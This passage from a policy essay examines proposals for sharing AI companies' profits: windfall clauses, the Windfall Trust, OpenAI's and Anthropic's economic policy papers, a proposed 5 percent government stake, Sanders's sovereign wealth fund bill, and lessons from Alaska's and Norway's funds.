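A company that reached the 20 percent bracket would earn at least $1.2 trillion a year, more than all but a few governments collect. It could outspend the distributor in court or put pressure on lawmakers and judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a country with strong courts, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They admit these measures might not be enough.

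Taxes, charity law and OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general all have the same weakness, so it doesn't count against the clause in particular. It is also another reason to transfer some of the shares to an outside body before the company is that rich.

### Rivals that refuse to sign

Investors might prefer a company that keeps all of its profit. If a signer gives up 8.5 percent of its profit, a rival that earns the same amount can offer investors about 9 percent more. Over time the signer could find it harder to raise money, and a less public-spirited company might win.

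O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the signer could pay the distributor in shares and let new investors' shares rank ahead of the distributor's. New investors would then lose nothing, but the distributor's claim would be weaker. They take this objection very seriously, and write that a clause that unavoidably distorted incentives might not be worth pursuing.

Some later work is about the opposite possibility, that a clause could make competition safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) start from the pressure on competing companies to release powerful AI before it is safe. They point out that each company would need a reason to join and would have to trust the others to keep their word.

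*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build AGI. If the winner takes everything, a company may release its system too early for fear of losing. If the two split the prize equally, that incentive disappears and each can decide when to release based on the risk. The paper suggests a windfall clause as a way to share the prize.

That result doesn't carry over to the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues describe. A winner with a $2 trillion profit would keep 91.5 percent of it, and the rest would go to the public instead of the losing company, whose owners would gain only as members of the public. To calm a race in the way the model predicts, rivals would have to promise each other large payments, and competition authorities might well object.

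### Who would choose the recipients

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that managers would end up controlling the money. If a chief executive owns 10 percent of a company and the clause takes half its profit, the executive's share falls from 10 percent of the profit to 5 percent, but the executive also decides which causes get the half the clause takes. Someone with strong political views might prefer this to keeping the full 10 percent, and might race harder to stop a rival from getting the same power.

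A commenter replied that the 2020 report would send the money to bodies outside the company's control. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three such bodies. The first is a fund whose experts would support whatever most improves human welfare. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would use AI to pursue goals governments have already agreed on, such as ending hunger. For the expert fund, they also suggest giving an outsider the contractual right to sue managers who misuse the money, since attorneys general often have little incentive to do so.

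The post's author answered that no company seemed to have set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over any that was set up. The objection is therefore about how companies would carry out the idea, and naming the recipients in the contract would largely address it. It applies more strongly to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund because the company will direct the fund's gifts itself, although it has ruled out lobbying and political giving (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*).

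### Why not just tax the profits?

Elected governments have a better claim than a company's chosen distributor to decide how to spend a windfall, and they are better at collecting money from people who don't want to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept both points but argue for the clause because it needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and because it can send money abroad, which national taxes mostly don't do.

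*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) supports the international part of this argument by pointing out that an AI company's profits may depend on workers, users, data and natural resources in many countries, so the country that taxes the company isn't the only one with a fair claim. But taxes could also pay for an international fund. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach, which seems right while governments have not yet agreed on anything better.

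Governments could still tax the profit that the clause covers. Because the obligation is based on profit before tax, the clause and the tax together could in theory take more than 100 percent of a very large profit. The drafters could avoid this by basing the obligation on profit after tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

### Adoption and the Windfall Trust

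No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works roughly like one version that O'Keefe and colleagues considered, in which a company would issue shares to a nonprofit once the company's value passed a certain level. The main difference is that the warrant's shares would go to OpenAI's own nonprofit instead of an independent distributor.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the other. If the company earned $200 billion and paid it all out as dividends, the fund's 5 percent would receive $10 billion, compared with $0.8 billion due under the clause. At $2 trillion, the fund would receive $100 billion, while $170.8 billion would be due under the clause. The fund would therefore receive more than the clause requires at any profit up to about $1.5 trillion, provided the company paid out all its profit as dividends. The fund's weakness is that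 outsiders have no contract to enforce. Phil Buchanan, who leads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it was hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract".

The sketch of a trust for everyone alive became the basis for an organization, the Windfall Trust. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes the early plan, in which the trust would hold the clause's money for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. The income floor would rise as more money came in. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* presents a similar aim, a worldwide safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

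With no signers, the trust had no windfall to distribute, and it has since changed roles. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a policy accelerator that helps governments and societies prepare for AI's economic effects. The trust has published an atlas of policy proposals, which its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents as a response to governments' lack of a plan for large-scale job losses. Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, still pursues the original ambition in *The Missing Institution*, which argues for a global dividend system in case AI breaks the link between work and income.

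OpenAI has shown more interest in studying windfall proposals than in signing a windfall clause. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* includes a Windfall Trust project on national working groups. In May 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* listed "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the proposals worth studying and piloting, alongside higher taxes on capital and public wealth funds.

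## Proposals for public shares, wealth funds and taxes

A law can take part of an AI company's gains whether or not the company has promised anything. The law would apply to Google and Meta on the same terms as OpenAI, and nobody would have to settle what "benefits all of humanity" means before collecting the money. But a law applies only within the jurisdiction of the government that passes it, and most of the proposals so far are American and would pay Americans.

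### What the government would take

A government could take shares in AI companies, tax their profit or revenue, or charge for the use of computing. The choice matters because a company such as Anthropic can be worth $2 trillion and still make a loss, so a tax on profit might raise nothing.

| What the government takes | Example | Who receives it | Amount from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, once | OpenAI's suggestion of 5 percent | The American public, through a fund | $100 billion |
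| Shares, once | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, 50 percent | The American public, through a fund | $1 trillion |
| Shares, every year | Sam Altman's 2021 plan, 2.5 percent | Adult American citizens | $50 billion in the first year |
| Profit | The existing federal tax of 21 percent | The federal budget | Little or nothing while it makes a loss |
| Revenue | A levy of 10 percent, a rate invented for illustration | Whoever Congress chose | $3.3 billion on nine months' revenue |

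A charge on computing, or on tokens (the small units of text by which companies measure AI use), would also raise money from a company that makes a loss. But customers would probably pay part of any tax on sales or use, whereas a levy on shares falls on the owners. If a company passed on a 10 percent revenue levy in full, a $20 subscription would rise to about $22. A charge on tokens would also give the company a reason to cut back its free version.

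### Altman's levy on companies and land

Altman proposed a public fund of company shares years before OpenAI did. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, a 2021 essay, he predicted that AI would push down the price of labor and shift power to the owners of companies and land. His "American Equity Fund" would take 2.5 percent of large companies' market value each year, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of privately owned land, in cash. Every adult citizen would get an equal part of both.

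Altman estimated that within a decade each adult would receive about $13,500 a year, assuming that American companies and land roughly doubled in value. For 250 million adults, that comes to $3.4 trillion a year, about half of what the federal government spent in 2024.

Each year's levy would leave existing shareholders with 97.5 percent of the stake they had before. After ten years they would own 78 percent of their original stake, and after 27 years about half. But if the company's value grew by 10 percent a year, their holding would still grow in value by 7.25 percent a year. The levy would therefore be much less of a burden on owners in a boom than in a slump.

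The levy covers land and all large companies, so the fund would still have income if competition wiped out AI companies' profits and the gains went to landowners and chipmakers instead.

William Gale, a tax expert at the Brookings Institution, debated the plan with Altman at a seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale said he loved the idea of making everybody an owner but expected people to move their money into things the tax doesn't cover, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that companies are easier to tax than people because they have a share price. A levy paid in shares hardly requires even a share price, since 2.5 percent of the shares is 2.5 percent of the company whatever it is worth, but officials would have to value every plot to collect the land tax.

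Gale suggested combining a consumption tax with a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He said the combination can favor poorer households more than the income tax does. He rejected a tax on robots because he couldn't say what a robot was, given that a washing machine also saves labor. A charge on tokens avoids that problem, but like a robot tax, it discourages the use of a productive tool.

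### The companies' policy papers

OpenAI's first economic policy paper, the Economic Blueprint of January 2025, relied on growth to spread the benefits of AI. It predicted that if the United States got AI policy right, small developers would thrive along with companies of all sizes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI went much further 15 months later. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces a paper that calls for a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens.

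In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels praises the paper as more visionary than anything from politicians, but notes that it doesn't specify how to finance the fund. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000. OpenAI concedes in the paper, as quoted by The Decoder, that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

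Anthropic began with a paper of ideas from outside experts. One set, taken from the tax scholar David Gamage, would tax a company's profits according to where its customers are and treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as a single business. A company could then save little by recording its profits in a tax haven.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its own *Economic Policy Framework*, which ties the response to the unemployment rate:

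- *About 5 percent:* the government expands the investment accounts it has begun to open for newborns, eventually to all working-age adults, and may put shares in AI companies into them.
- *About 10 percent:* it extends unemployment insurance and pays for retraining.
- *Above historical peaks:* it considers new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, and pays for a basic income or a wealth fund.

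The accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 takes about ten years to become $2,000, and Anthropic accepts that this can't make up for a job someone loses soon. Its plans are least definite for the worst case, in which owners would gain the most and workers would lose the most. For that case, it writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

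Anthropic does write, however, that if AI companies earn transformative returns, "they have an obligation to ensure those returns are broadly shared". That is stronger than anything in its certificate of incorporation. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released with the framework, suggests financing a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship program.

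### OpenAI's 5 percent proposal

The 5 percent figure comes from an early July 2026 Financial Times report that cited two people familiar with the talks, not from a document OpenAI published. Reuters relayed the report to other papers. According to The Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5pc stake FT reports*, Altman and his colleagues had suggested that the leading American AI companies each put 5 percent of their equity into a body like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The levy Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken as much in about two years and then continued.

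Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had privately pitched a government stake to officials for months. President Trump liked the general idea, telling reporters in June that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quoted a source who called the talks about a 5 percent stake "very preliminary". Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part, and Quartz (2026) noted that a deal might require an act of Congress. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement.

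OpenAI hasn't said where the shares would come from. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that the company could issue new ones or transfer existing ones, including the Foundation's. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 percent is worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all owners would lose value in proportion to their stakes, with the Foundation losing about $16 billion, assuming it still held 26 percent, and the others about $46 billion. If the Foundation handed over its own shares, it would lose the whole $62.5 billion.

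Under the second method, a charity for all of humanity would pay for a fund for Americans, while OpenAI's investors avoided a cost that investors in rival companies bore. The California agreement also requires the Foundation to hold its charitable assets in California, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the stake won't come from those assets. Issuing new nonvoting shares would avoid the problem, and OpenAI Group's board could probably do that without the Foundation's approval.

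### Sanders's bill

Sanders proposes a compulsory transfer ten times as large. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a fund under a seven-member commission. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) explains that the government would also get votes and seats on the companies' boards. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends to the public and that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs.

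His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. That would cost about $340 billion, or 5 percent of the fund. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares every year to raise the money.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the companies or their shareholders could challenge the law under the Constitution. They might argue that the government was seizing property without paying for it. They might also argue that the law imposes a direct tax, which Congress has to divide among the states by population unless it is a tax on income. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether that requirement applies to a tax on holding shares. A gift of 5 percent would raise neither objection. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January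 2027.

### Dividing $50 billion

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives 5 percent of its shares, worth $50 billion, to a public fund. A fund meant to last can't give away its shares, so suppose it pays out 3 percent of its value each year.

| | 340 million Americans | 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares, per person | $147 | $6 |
| Yearly payment, per person | $4.41 | 18 cents |

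A fund paying out 3 percent a year would need about $11 trillion to pay each American $1,000 annually, and about $27 trillion to pay everyone on earth $100. Neither payment would replace a wage. An online post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, argues that either the forecasts about AI are hype or 5 percent won't come close to covering the damage. This overlooks the possibility that AI could create great wealth without destroying most jobs, in which case a small public stake would be a welcome extra. But the objection is a fair reply to claims that 5 percent is an answer to mass unemployment.

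Americans are about 4 percent of humanity. If a national U.S. fund were OpenAI's only way of sharing its gains, the company would break its promise to benefit everyone, however generous the payments were. The fund could still help keep that promise if people elsewhere gained in other ways, such as through cheap AI or new medicines.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge the gap. OpenAI writes that the solutions "must ultimately be global", and Anthropic says it intends its principles to be global, while noting that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection. *Democratising AI* quotes an interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AI's benefits should go "to all of humanity, ideally". These statements don't include a way for a government such as Kenya's to collect a share of the gains. Kenya can copy Anthropic's ideas on unemployment insurance,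 but it can't order a Delaware company to hand over shares.

### Paying across borders

Kenya could, however, tax a share of a company's profit based on its sales to Kenyans. Under a rule like Gamage's, a company with $10 billion in profit and 2 percent of its sales in one country would owe tax there on $200 million of profit, which comes to $50 million at a rate of 25 percent. A draft treaty from 2023 would similarly let countries tax part of the profits of the largest and most profitable multinationals according to where their customers are. It can't take effect without the United States, and Trump disowned the wider tax deal in January 2025. The treaty also wouldn't cover companies that make a loss.

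Even a working treaty would favor countries whose people already buy a lot of AI. Singapore would collect far more per person than Nigeria, and a country without reliable electricity would get almost nothing. Only a payment not tied to sales would reach the people with the least access to AI. Yelizarova's proposed global dividend and the trust financed by the windfall clause would both work that way, but no government has adopted either.

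Congress could also reserve part of an American fund for people abroad. If half of the $50 billion went to the world's 800 million poorest people, each of them would have a stake worth about $31, and each American would still have one worth about $74. This would do much more good per dollar than a purely national fund. But it is hard to imagine Congress doing this soon, since the US government dismantled its main foreign aid agency in 2025.

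### Alaska and Norway

Alaska's experience suggests that voters like a dividend but can't rely on its size. The state amended its constitution in 1976 to save part of its oil income, and it has paid residents every year since 1982. Economists who studied the dividend found no fall in total employment, though more people worked part time. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payment. When oil income fell, the state began using the fund's earnings for public services. In 2017 its supreme court confirmed that the legislature decides the dividend each year. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 each in 2025.

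Norway's fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, supports the national budget rather than paying for checks to citizens. The government aims to spend only about 3 percent of it a year. The fund invests entirely abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that the Norwegian government regulates.

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, and they keep drilling because the oil can't move and the state bears a similar share of their losses. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI companies are too unlike such industries for this model to fit, and researchers and software can indeed move abroad. Fortune (2026) adds that Alaska's oil fund began with a straightforward source of income, whereas a national AI fund would begin with shares in companies that lose money.

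Alaska and Norway both turned income from one industry into a broad mix of investments. A fund that kept its AI shares would instead stay concentrated in one industry, and Futurism objects that OpenAI's plan would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. But AI shares are also a kind of insurance for workers, because they should rise in value if AI companies profit from replacing labor. OpenAI's proposal to include companies that adopt AI is a reasonable compromise, because the fund would lose less if one developer failed and would still gain if AI profits grew at the expense of wages.

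### Investment and capital flight

A one-time levy on shares can't discourage investments people have already made, but the fear of another levy can discourage new ones. If investors see a 20 percent chance of a second levy of 50 percent, new shares lose about 10 percent of their expected value, and some data centers or research projects are no longer worth financing. A levy of 5 percent would worry investors far less, and it is much smaller than the 34 percent move in Anthropic's share price in one morning.

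In 2021, Altman suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the rate of the tax he proposed. He also expected companies to consider moving abroad, and proposed taxing them according to how much of their revenue came from the United States. A company that moved its headquarters but kept its American customers would still owe the tax. It wouldn't stop investors from putting their next $10 billion into a foreign rival with few American customers, though American chips, researchers and buyers still give investors strong reasons to stay.

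### The government as owner and regulator

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with a large stake would make sure the companies never fail. It might also make sure that nothing slows them down. Axios observed that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. The 5 percent proposal became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware.

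Suppose regulators are considering blocking a model, and doing so would cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or $125 billion. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $6 billion, and one with a 50 percent stake about $62 billion. The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it takes 21 percent of the profit in tax, so a small stake makes this conflict of interest more visible without changing it much. A 50 percent stake with seats on the board would make officials responsible for the business they are supposed to regulate.

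The American government has already accepted this conflict. American Action Forum reports that the government has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, including 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. An AI fund could reduce the conflict by holding nonvoting shares under independent trustees. Neither OpenAI nor Trump has said publicly how a fund would work, and Fortune noted in June that nobody had settled how the money would reach households.

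### Whose duty is it?

Many people suspect the companies' motives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says they may want government contracts and Trump's friendship. Critics of OpenAI's April paper called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune (2026). These motives are plausible, but they would not change the dividend a fund pays.

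The companies can argue that supporting a law is the most effective way to carry out the mission. OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and sharing its own profits can't do that if rivals earn most of the money. A law would bind the rivals too. Anthropic makes a similar argument about job losses, writing that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to others.

That argument is much weaker for a gift of shares. Giving away 5 percent doesn't delay a product or raise its price, and the owners lose less than they might in a bad week on the stock market. Anthropic committed 5 percent to its Public Benefit Fund in October without waiting for Google or Congress, though it kept control of the money. OpenAI could go further and give new shares to an independent trust for people in every country. It has instead made its contribution part of a plan for the whole industry,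 which gives it a reason to contribute nothing while others are reluctant.

A company that supports a tax also pays nothing until the tax passes. Its support would mean more if Anthropic endorsed a particular rate, or if OpenAI published its terms and lobbied for them in Congress. Even then, the companies could hand only part of their duty to the US government. The government can take responsibility for Americans, but unlike OpenAI, it has never promised to share AI's gains with people in other countries.
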